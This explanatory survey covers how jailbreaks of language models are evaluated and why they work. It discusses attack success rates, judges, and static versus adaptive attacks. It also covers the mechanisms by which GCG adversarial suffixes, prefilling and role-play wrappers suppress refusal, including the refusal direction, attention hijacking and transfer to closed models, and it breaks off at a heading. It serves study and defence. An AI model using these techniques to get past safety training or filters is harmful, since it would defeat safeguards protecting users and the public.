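# Red-teaming breadth in safety evaluations: how many attack configurations are enough, and how role-play and adversarial suffix attacks differ

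## What is being measured when a defence is red-teamed?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find out where its safeguards fail. For the large language models behind chat assistants, the safeguards are whatever stops the model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon, and the attack is usually text. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it would refuse if asked plainly. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines jailbreaking as writing and submitting prompts meant to get past safeguards.

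Red-teaming usually produces a number. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a figure depends on the set of attacks, the effort behind each attack and the rule for what counts as a refusal, as well as on the model.

### Where refusals come from

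A language model first learns to continue text, and it learns most of its refusal behaviour later. In the simplest method, described in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. This makes each word of the written refusal more probable after the harmful request, while ordinary questions and answers in the same mix keep the model useful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a mix with about 5% refusals was often enough to get safe responses to roughly 95% of harmful prompts.

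Developers then usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns from people's ratings of its outputs. They also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to refuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods and adds that attackers routinely find new attacks that still work.

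The model learns imperfect cues from such examples. Xue and colleagues found that some of these cues are harmless, so the model also refuses innocent requests that contain them. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods across three models: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and preference optimisation (training on preferred and rejected answers). The method changed how the models computed refusal internally. None of the methods simultaneously spread refusal beyond a few fragile components, preserved general capability and kept refusals correctable through small edits. Two models could therefore refuse the same plain requests but differ in how easily an attack undoes the refusal.

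### What counts as a defence

A defence is anything that developers add to stop harmful output, such as refusal training. xAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists safety training alongside system prompts and filters. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before the conversation, and a protective one tells the model what to decline. A filter is usually a separate classifier that screens the user's message before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), adds methods that intervene while the model is writing, for instance by shifting its choice of words towards safe continuations.

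Companies combine several layers of defence. OpenAI uses trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection, and Anthropic uses classifiers with access controls, safety training and monitoring. Anthropic also gives its classifiers a "safety margin", which means they block some harmless requests so that it can be more confident of blocking harmful ones. A red-teaming result therefore applies only to the layers that were active during the test. It also needs to be reported with the share of harmless requests blocked, because a system that blocks everything would get a perfect score against attacks.

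### A story around the request, or a string after it

An attack family is a group of attacks that share one method. The two families that matter most here are role-play and adversarial suffix attacks. A harmless request for an onion soup recipe can show how they differ.

A role-play prompt might ask the model to play Odile, who has run a harbour inn for forty years, on a stormy evening when a new cook arrives, and have her dictate a soup recipe to the cook in numbered steps. The prompt still asks for the soup in plain words. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) calls the text around the request a roleplay wrapper and defines it as a template with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the response.

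An adversarial suffix attack leaves the request unchanged and adds a string after it, such as "vellum ]] therefore sixty (( plinth", a made-up example that does nothing. Real suffixes come from an automated search over tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Most suffix attacks build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm from 2023. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG typically takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a 20-token suffix. That is 256,000 queries, whereas a person can write the innkeeper prompt in a few minutes.

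### What the attacker can get at

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three grades of access. An attacker with full access to the weights, the numbers that make up the model, can compute gradients, which indicate how a change to each input token would shift the output. GCG needs these gradients, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute them.

An attacker who can see only output probabilities has no gradients, but can change a token and check whether a compliant opening has become more likely. That is enough to search for a suffix by trial and error. An attacker who can see only text can still use role-play, translation, ciphers and persuasion, and can have a second language model rewrite a prompt after each refusal, as in an attack called PAIR. This attacker can also find a suffix on an open model and send it to a closed one, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call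 a transfer attack in *Comparison requires valid measurement*.

Anyone can use role-play, but running GCG directly on the target model requires its weights. An evaluation can easily test a weaker attacker than the one a model will meet. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems against an attacker who controls only the prompt. Its scores are informative about attacks by people typing into a chat window, but much less so about attacks by someone who has downloaded the model.

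### Counting configurations

"We tested it against GCG" names a family and leaves most of the test open. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, point out that GCG depends on the suffix length, the number of optimisation steps and the random seed, and PAIR on a choice of template, the number of conversation rounds, the number of parallel streams and the model that does the rewriting. To repeat a test, an evaluator has to fix all of the following:

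- the seed request, meaning the plain harmful request that the attack wraps, extends or rewrites
- the attack family
- the family's settings, such as template, length or language
- the number of tries at each request
- the search budget, or how many steps or queries the attack may spend on building its prompt
- the target system, with its system prompt, its filters and its temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word)
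- the judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful

An attack configuration is one attack family with a fixed group of settings, number of tries and budget. The evaluator keeps the seed requests, target and judge the same when comparing configurations.

The number of responses to score grows quickly as a test varies more features of the attack. For example, a hypothetical test with three personas and four scenarios, each run with and without a follow-up message, has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 role-play configurations. Suffixes of two lengths, with three search budgets and five random seeds, add another 30. With 100 seed requests and ten tries each, these 54 configurations produce 54,000 responses for the judge to score, and testing the system again without its output filter doubles that.

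In real test suites, too, the possible attacks far outnumber those tested. The organisation FAR.AI assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, which combine into more than 100 million distinct variants (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It built 1,500 of these for its tests, fewer than one in 60,000.

### The judge and the success rate

A judge normally compares the response with the seed request rather than the attack prompt, which may hide what the attacker wanted. The crudest judge searches the response for a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method doesn't test whether the response answers the request.

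Timm and colleagues use a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if a model rates the response as compliant, relevant and sufficiently full of the harmful details requested. On 600 human-labelled responses, this procedure wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of three Anthropic models, counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agree. Strict criteria like these reduce false alarms, but every jailbreak they miss makes the defence look slightly better than it is.

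The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts, or of seed requests, for which an attack obtains harmful output. The "or" hides a real difference. Here are two invented defences, each facing the same four requests with five tries per request:

| Seed request | Successes against defence X | Successes against defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
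| ASR per attempt | 7 of 20 = 35% | 7 of 20 = 35% |
| ASR per seed request | 3 of 4 = 75% | 2 of 4 = 50% |

Per attempt the defences are equal. Per seed request X is clearly worse, because its failures are spread over more requests. An attacker who needs one good answer and can keep asking cares about the rate per request, and Chouldechova and colleagues observe that published ASRs generally count goals in this way, despite the name. (Counting a request as broken when any of several configurations breaks it gives the union coverage.)

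The success rate per request rises with the number of tries even if the attack gets no better. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p = 1%, the chance is about 60% after 90 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which Generation Exploitation, an attack that samples answers under many output settings, had an 89% success rate on a Llama 2 model, while GCG had 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 responses per request to choose from, whereas GCG had only one, so the two percentages measure different things and can't show which attack is stronger.

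A success rate also needs a baseline, since some systems answer some harmful requests without any attack. The MLCommons benchmark runs its 264 seed requests plain and then under attack, and counts unsafe responses both times. Across all systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may be robust to the attacks, or they may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or refused because a prompt looked like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asked for.

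### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack set is a fixed list of prompts, written before the defence under test and not adjusted to it. Such lists take little effort to run, and everyone can use the same one. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence. For example, if a filter blocks anything resembling gibberish, a list of old suffixes will have a success rate of zero against it. An attacker who knows about the filter will write readable prompts instead, and the developer can't infer from that zero how well the defence would resist them.

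An automated attack can be dynamic without being adaptive. Timm and colleagues call methods "dynamic" if they query the target repeatedly and change the prompt in response, as GCG does. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers often run such methods off the shelf, on a small budget and without considering how the defence works.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what a red team should establish. Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence robust if any adaptive attack defeats it, and they assume an attacker with plenty of computing power so that the result reflects only the defence. Timm and colleagues leave out dynamic attacks because they are expensive, describe their standard as a minimum, and measure how much it costs to find a successful attack. Finding one prompt pattern that worked on more than 75% of the requests in some area of harm cost them about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278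 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both approaches seem reasonable, but a high cost is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed adaptive attack, because it applies only to the search method used.

### Inside the model

Success rates show that an attack worked, but explaining why requires looking at the model's internal state. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden activations, and updates that list layer by layer using information from earlier tokens. A chat template surrounds the user's message with special tokens that mark where the message ends and the reply begins. The model reads the last of these, the assistant-start tokens, just before it begins its answer. By then the activations can carry information from the whole prompt, so they are a natural place to look for what influences the model to refuse or comply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language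 Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, identified a "refusal direction" in these activations whose strength helps determine whether the model refuses.

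## How does an adversarial suffix get past a model's refusal?

A computer search builds an adversarial suffix token by token, keeping whatever makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, which is why the suffix looks random. In the models that researchers have examined internally, all fairly small, a successful suffix weakens the refusal signal just before the answer begins, largely by reducing the request's influence on the model.

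### The search for an agreeable opening

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG as an automatic alternative to writing jailbreaks by hand. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its response by agreeing and repeating the request. For a request for an onion soup recipe, the target would be "Sure, here is a recipe for onion soup". Repeating the request keeps the search on topic. If the target were only "Sure", a suffix could succeed by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. A specific harmful answer would be a worse target because most requests have many possible answers, and the suffix would serve only one request.

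A language model gives each possible next token a probability, which depends on all the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the target's tokens gives the probability of the whole opening. GCG's loss, the quantity it tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that product:

loss = −log p(target opening | request, suffix)

In an invented example with a three-token target, a model that normally refuses might give the first token a probability of 0.001 and then, once the answer has started agreeably, give the other two 0.9 and 0.8. The product is 0.00072 and the loss is about 7.2. If a suffix raises only the first probability, to 0.5, the loss falls to about 1.0. The loss is calculated only from the target tokens, not from the harmful instructions that would follow, so the attack relies on the model to go on as it has started.

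### How GCG picks each token

Tokens come from a fixed list, so a search can't adjust them gradually. A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow 640,000 single-token swaps, too many to try at every step. GCG therefore makes a shortlist using one gradient calculation, which estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would lower the loss at each position in the suffix.

These estimates are rough because a gradient is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. So GCG keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, picks 512 of the resulting 5,120 swaps at random, and runs the model on each one to measure the actual loss. It then makes the swap with the lowest loss and repeats the process from the new suffix. The original settings use 500 steps, which adds up to 256,000 evaluations for one suffix.

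The same procedure can add up the losses over several requests to find one suffix that works on all of them. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 84 of the new requests. In a separate run, Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, gave harmful answers to 98.

An attack's success depends heavily on how well it searches for a suffix. An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way as GCG but considers swaps at only one position per step. With the same number of evaluations per step, it got Llama 2 to produce 3% of a set of exact harmful strings, compared with 57% for GCG. Before GCG, some researchers reported that they couldn't find reliable attacks by automatic search. GCG's success suggests that those failures were due to weak searches rather than robust models.

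### Why the first few tokens matter

An agreeable opening is a useful target because safety training mainly affects how a response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the same harmful answers to safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models and to their base models, and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on, when the trained model predicted the rest of the answer much as the base model did.

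Starting an answer with the words of a refusal can make even a model without safety training refuse. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary text that an apology usually continues as an apology. Conversely, when they started the safety-trained model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, a technique called prefilling, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

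Qi and colleagues trace this shallowness to the training data. People who write example refusals don't usually write half a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful beginnings that would be penalized.

They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary questions and answers. The attack success rates changed as follows:

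| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The extra training nearly stopped prefilling attacks, but GCG still worked on almost a fifth of the requests. This may be because GCG can search for a new suffix that works on the retrained model, while a prefilled opening is fixed. The suffix may also do more than change the opening of the response.

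Later training methods affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that, across three models, suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard preference optimisation, including tokens well past the opening. It also made the models more resistant to prefilling. Given the GCG results from Qi and colleagues, resistance to suffixes may not improve by as much.

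### The refusal direction

The model's internal state already differs between harmful and harmless requests before it writes anything. Arditi and colleagues used this difference to find the refusal direction in 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the request. For each layer and token position, they subtracted one average from the other:

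candidate direction = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

Arditi and colleagues tried every candidate direction on separate requests and kept the one that best controlled refusal. When they erased that direction from the activations at every layer and token, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Since changing the direction changes the behaviour, the direction helps cause refusal. It is less clear what it represents, and Arditi and colleagues accept that it might be something like "harm" or "danger".

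"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that leads it to refuse. The test used one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and ran 128 harmful requests alone, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction was strong for the requests alone and stayed strong with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it was about as weak as for harmless requests.

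Arditi and colleagues also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction. Each attention head is a separate channel that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. These eight heads normally draw mainly on the request, but with the adversarial suffix they drew much more on the suffix. The result comes from one suffix on one small model, and the researchers present it as preliminary.

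Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. On each of four models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, they made 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 requests, then tried every suffix on all the other requests. For each pair of suffix and request, they measured the "push", which is how far the suffix moved the activations away from the refusal direction.

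A bigger push went with a higher chance of success on all four models. After controlling for how strongly the plain request activated the direction, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by between 21 and 37 on the others. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one predicted very little. Some suffixes failed on the request GCG had optimised them for but worked on others, so an evaluator who tries each suffix only on its own request will miss some successful attacks.

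Some studies find that suffixes hide the harm itself, but Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides evidence that they are. Pushing activations along a harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. A suffix could therefore stop a refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

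### From the suffix to the assistant-start tokens

The most detailed account of how a suffix gets past a model's refusal is Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif's *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, optimising each against a single request. They combined these with 741 harmful requests to get nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

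Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention between the suffix and one group of later tokens at a time, in every layer. Blocking it for the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn made nearly all the attacks fail, while blocking it for the opening of the answer did so only occasionally.

The attacks might have failed only because cutting the suffix's link to the assistant-start tokens removed the model's agreeable opening. To check, the researchers forced the answer to start with "Sure", and nearly all the attacks still failed. When they repeated the test with a whole agreeable opening, cutting the link still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. So the suffix passes on more than the instruction to begin with "Sure", which may help explain why the deeper training by Qi and colleagues weakened GCG less than it weakened prefilling.

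Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether they could make failed attacks succeed. They matched 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests. They then copied the output of the attention layers at the assistant-start tokens, a handful of template tokens, from each successful run into the failed one, leaving the failed prompt unchanged. This was enough to make most of the failed attacks succeed. Also copying the outputs at the first few answer tokens helped only a little more.

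*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also points to these tokens. It inserted them partway through an answer and found that activations at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly than activations at the generated words did. If a model's assessment of harm is concentrated in so few tokens, a suffix only has to overwhelm the assessment there.

**Measuring the suffix against the request.** Attention output at a token is a sum of contributions from the tokens before it and the token itself, so it is possible to work out each one's share. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this for the last assistant-start token. If Y is the total attention output there and Y(suffix) is the part that comes from the suffix, then

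dominance of the suffix = (Y(suffix) · Y) / ‖Y‖²

where the dot is the inner product, which measures how far the two vectors point the same way. The scores of all the contributing tokens add up to 1. A suffix with a score of 0.9 supplies nine-tenths of the output in the direction the output actually takes.

In one example on Gemma2, the request's influence faded after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15. Across 30 requests, GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other text in the same place, including random characters, historical facts, formatting instructions and a hand-written order to comply. The hand-written order is itself a known jailbreak, so not every jailbreak has such strong dominance.

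Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate more. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55 at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The pattern remained among prompts that the model refused, so it can't simply be a by-product of the model complying. But the correlation is moderate and leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained.

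Ben-Tov and colleagues used these findings to build a defence that needs no retraining. It reduces the strongest 1% of all attention links from the user's message to the assistant-start tokens to a tenth of their strength. It works without detecting whether the message contains a suffix. On 1,500 GCG prompts, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2-2B, to 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and to 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two percentage points.

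This is good evidence for the mechanism, since interfering with it stops most of the attacks. It is weaker evidence for the defence, because the test used a static set of suffixes that GCG had found without the defence in place. An adaptive attacker would run the search again with the defence on, and might find suffixes that spread their influence over more links.

### Suffixes made of readable words

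A suffix can be gibberish or contain meaningful words. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied suffixes that contain framing words such as "fictional" and "satirical". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once, to make them easier to interpret.

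Yeo and colleagues treated features that mattered for refusal across seven kinds of harm as refusal features, and those specific to certain kinds, such as violence or drugs, as harm features. Suppressing the harm features lowered the activity of the refusal features by 48% on Gemma 2 2B and 51% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 5% and 19% when random features were suppressed. This suggests that harmful content activates harm features, which help activate the refusal features.

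Yeo and colleagues then added the suffixes one token at a time and measured the refusal features. In one example on Gemma, most of the drop came at a single framing word. After that word, suppressing the harm features made much less difference, as if the word had already broken the link between the harm features and the refusal features. Complete suffixes lowered the refusal features by 72% on Gemma and 35% on Llama. Readable and unreadable suffixes thus have a similar effect on refusal, but Yeo and colleagues didn't test whether their suffixes also dominate attention. These suffixes may well work differently, because words like "fictional" could change how the model interprets the request.

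Yeo and colleagues chose these suffixes because they found GCG ineffective on both models, although Ben-Tov and colleagues used it to attack models from the same two families. These results may conflict less than they seem to. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' baseline runs, the average GCG suffix worked on 11% of new requests on Gemma2, 2% on Llama 3.1 and 35% on Qwen2.5. A team that tries a few suffixes on Llama 3.1 could easily see almost no successful attacks, while a team that generates a thousand for Gemma finds some very strong ones.

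### What the attack tests, and who can run it

A GCG attack tests a model's trained refusal, especially how well it survives interference just before the answer begins. The request stays in plain words, so an input filter can still check it, and an output filter can check the harmful answer. Some filters also look for odd text, which role-play prompts don't contain. A system with weak trained refusals can therefore still block suffix attacks, or the other way round, and only a test with the filters switched off can separate the effect of the refusals from that of the filters.

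The developer of a closed model can run GCG on it directly, but outsiders who see only its output text have to find suffixes on an open model and hope they also work on the closed one.

Zou and colleagues showed that this sometimes works. They searched on Vicuna and a similar open model, Guanaco, and sent the suffixes to five closed models along with 388 harmful requests:

| Closed model | Plain request | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | At least one of several suffixes |
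|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

The final column includes suffixes from searches that also used Guanaco. The PaLM 2 figures are inflated because they count an attack as successful if any of eight answers was harmful, but the range is still wide. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes may have worked better on the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Testing with suffixes from a single source can be misleading. Claude 1 resisted nearly all the suffixes found on Vicuna alone, but failed on almost half the requests when tested with the larger set.

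A longer search doesn't guarantee better transfer. In one run, success on closed models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then began to fall, while the loss on the open models kept slowly decreasing. The suffix had started to fit peculiarities of the open models used in the search. Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen suffixes did on Llama.

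Two models with the same data and safety training may have different weak points. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and compared which of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts each one failed to refuse. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. When only the random seed of the pretraining run differed, the correlation fell to 0.811. The prompts were jailbreak templates rather than GCG suffixes, so the result doesn't measure suffix transfer directly. But if templates in ordinary language are this sensitive to the pretraining run, strings fitted to one model's gradients are unlikely to be much less sensitive.

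Researchers still test transfer with suffixes found on old models. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) ran GCG at its full default budget, but for closed models it used suffixes found on Vicuna, an open model from 2023. A low score in such a test shows that those suffixes don't transfer to the newer model. It doesn't show what a search on a more closely related model, or on the target itself, would find.

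To save compute, *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, made its GCG suffixes on Llama 3 8B with 200 steps of 32 candidates each. That is 6,400 evaluations, or 2.5% of GCG's original budget. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found that GCG's success rate also changed substantially depending on where in the prompt the optimised tokens were placed. A test that only puts them at the end covers one of several possible placements.

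### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters that answer directly. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so an agreeable opening may have less effect on the final answer, and the model could still refuse after those steps.

Direct tests of this are scarce. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, and on two much smaller models. They used GPT-4o as the judge and averaged over ten random seeds:

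| Model | AdvBench requests | Coding requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack, perhaps because the search gets stuck more easily in them. This is difficult to establish from three models, since GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the others in its training and use of reasoning. Tan and colleagues also suggest that attacks succeeded more often on coding requests because harmful intent is harder to recognise in code, which would make the model's reasoning about harm a less reliable check.

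They also limited the search to 200 steps of 100 candidates, about 8% of the original 256,000 evaluations, to keep the computing manageable. A search that is long enough for a model with half a billion parameters may be too short for one forty times larger, so the 4.0% success rate may be due as much to the short search as to the model. Separating the two requires running the attack for longer and checking whether the success rate keeps rising.

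## How does a role-play prompt get past a model's refusal?

A role-play prompt surrounds a harmful request with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer, all in ordinary language. In tests on open models, the activations at the request's tokens still encoded that the request was harmful, but much less of that information was present at the assistant-start tokens, the last tokens the model processes before it answers.

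### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

In the innkeeper example, Odile is the persona, the new cook's arrival is the scenario, and the order to dictate the recipe in numbered steps makes up the closing instructions. The request for onion soup is separate from these three parts, so an evaluator can remove any of them and measure what changes.

In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. They produced 1,364 conversations, and 696 of them (51%) used impersonation, fiction or an innocent-looking context, the most common of seven attack families. These attacks succeeded in 105 conversations (15.1%). When students simply asked, without any technique, they succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations (6.4%).

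Most conversations combined several techniques, so 15.1% isn't the success rate of role-play alone. Some tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a secret word, also had little to do with getting harmful help. The figures are better evidence of what people try first than of how well role-play works. In combined attacks, students gave the model a role 331 times, and in 240 of these the role was another AI. The technique they used most often by itself was presenting the request as something harmless, such as academic research. It was the only technique used in successful attacks on all nine tasks.

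Language models can also write these prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues mention persona modulation, a 2023 attack that bypasses a model's refusal by getting it to adopt a persona, and GUARD, a 2024 system in which several language models play different roles and write jailbreaks together. They tested a simpler method inspired by GUARD, with three generated prompts for each of 50 requests. At least one prompt turned a refusal into a harmful answer for 62% of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 58% on Gemma 2 9B and 46% on Qwen2.5 7B.

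### Why following instructions can defeat refusal

The usual explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two ways safety training can fail. The first is "competing objectives". A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt where refusing would mean ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way.

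Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests. When they told GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable phrase, it gave harmful answers to 22% of them, compared with 6% when the phrase was just "Hello!" Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal succeeded 25% of the time, while instructions to do the opposite never succeeded. The samples are small (22% is seven requests), but the content of the instructions clearly mattered.

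The second failure, "mismatched generalisation", occurs because a model learns its abilities from much more varied text than its safety training covers. For example, GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of them. GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't understand the encoded requests, so the attack rarely worked on it.

Wei and colleagues explained role-play mainly by competing objectives. Their example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a widely shared prompt that gives the model detailed instructions for playing a character and asks it to start its answers with the character's name. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts requests framed as "for research" in the same category. Competing objectives seems the right explanation for role-play, since a role-play prompt in plain English doesn't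 depend on an unfamiliar format.

Safety training also interferes with role-play. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), a benchmark of fictional characters at four moral levels, found that models played characters less convincingly as the characters became less moral, with the sharpest drop for egoists and villains. But attackers don't need villains, because asking a model to play a respectable professional works well, as the experiments below show.

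Mismatched generalisation may still play some part. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and a popular role-play prompt that worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 never worked on Claude. Another worked on 50% of requests with GPT-4 and 9% with Claude. If training on role-play helps this much, role-play prompts probably worked partly because of a lack of such training.

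But Claude also refused a harmless request when Wei and colleagues put it inside the same role-play prompts. It may have learned to refuse those prompts regardless of the request inside them. At least one other attack still worked on each of the 32 requests. Wei and colleagues could observe only the outputs of these closed models, so they couldn't check either explanation against the models' internal computations.

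### Four wrappers on four models

Chowdhury and colleagues did look inside, using four open models. They wrote four role-play wrappers, which present the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise or a historical case study. They then put 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, into each wrapper. The table gives the refusal rates, averaged over the four wrappers:

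| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, role-play | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

Refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%. They also varied by wrapper. On AdvBench, Llama refused 0.8% of requests in the academic wrapper and 13.3% in the historical one.

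For Llama and both Qwen models, the plain prompts came with a short system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts did not. Part of the drop in these figures could therefore come from removing that message. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so its drop has to come from the wrappers.

The other problem is the judge, which for three of the models was a program that looked for refusal phrases and signs of step-by-step content. In a later run on 257 of the AdvBench requests, a language model judged the answers instead, and Gemma's refusal rate on plain requests was 98.8%, compared with 52.7% in the table. The runs differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests the program missed many of Gemma's refusals.

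### How the parts combine

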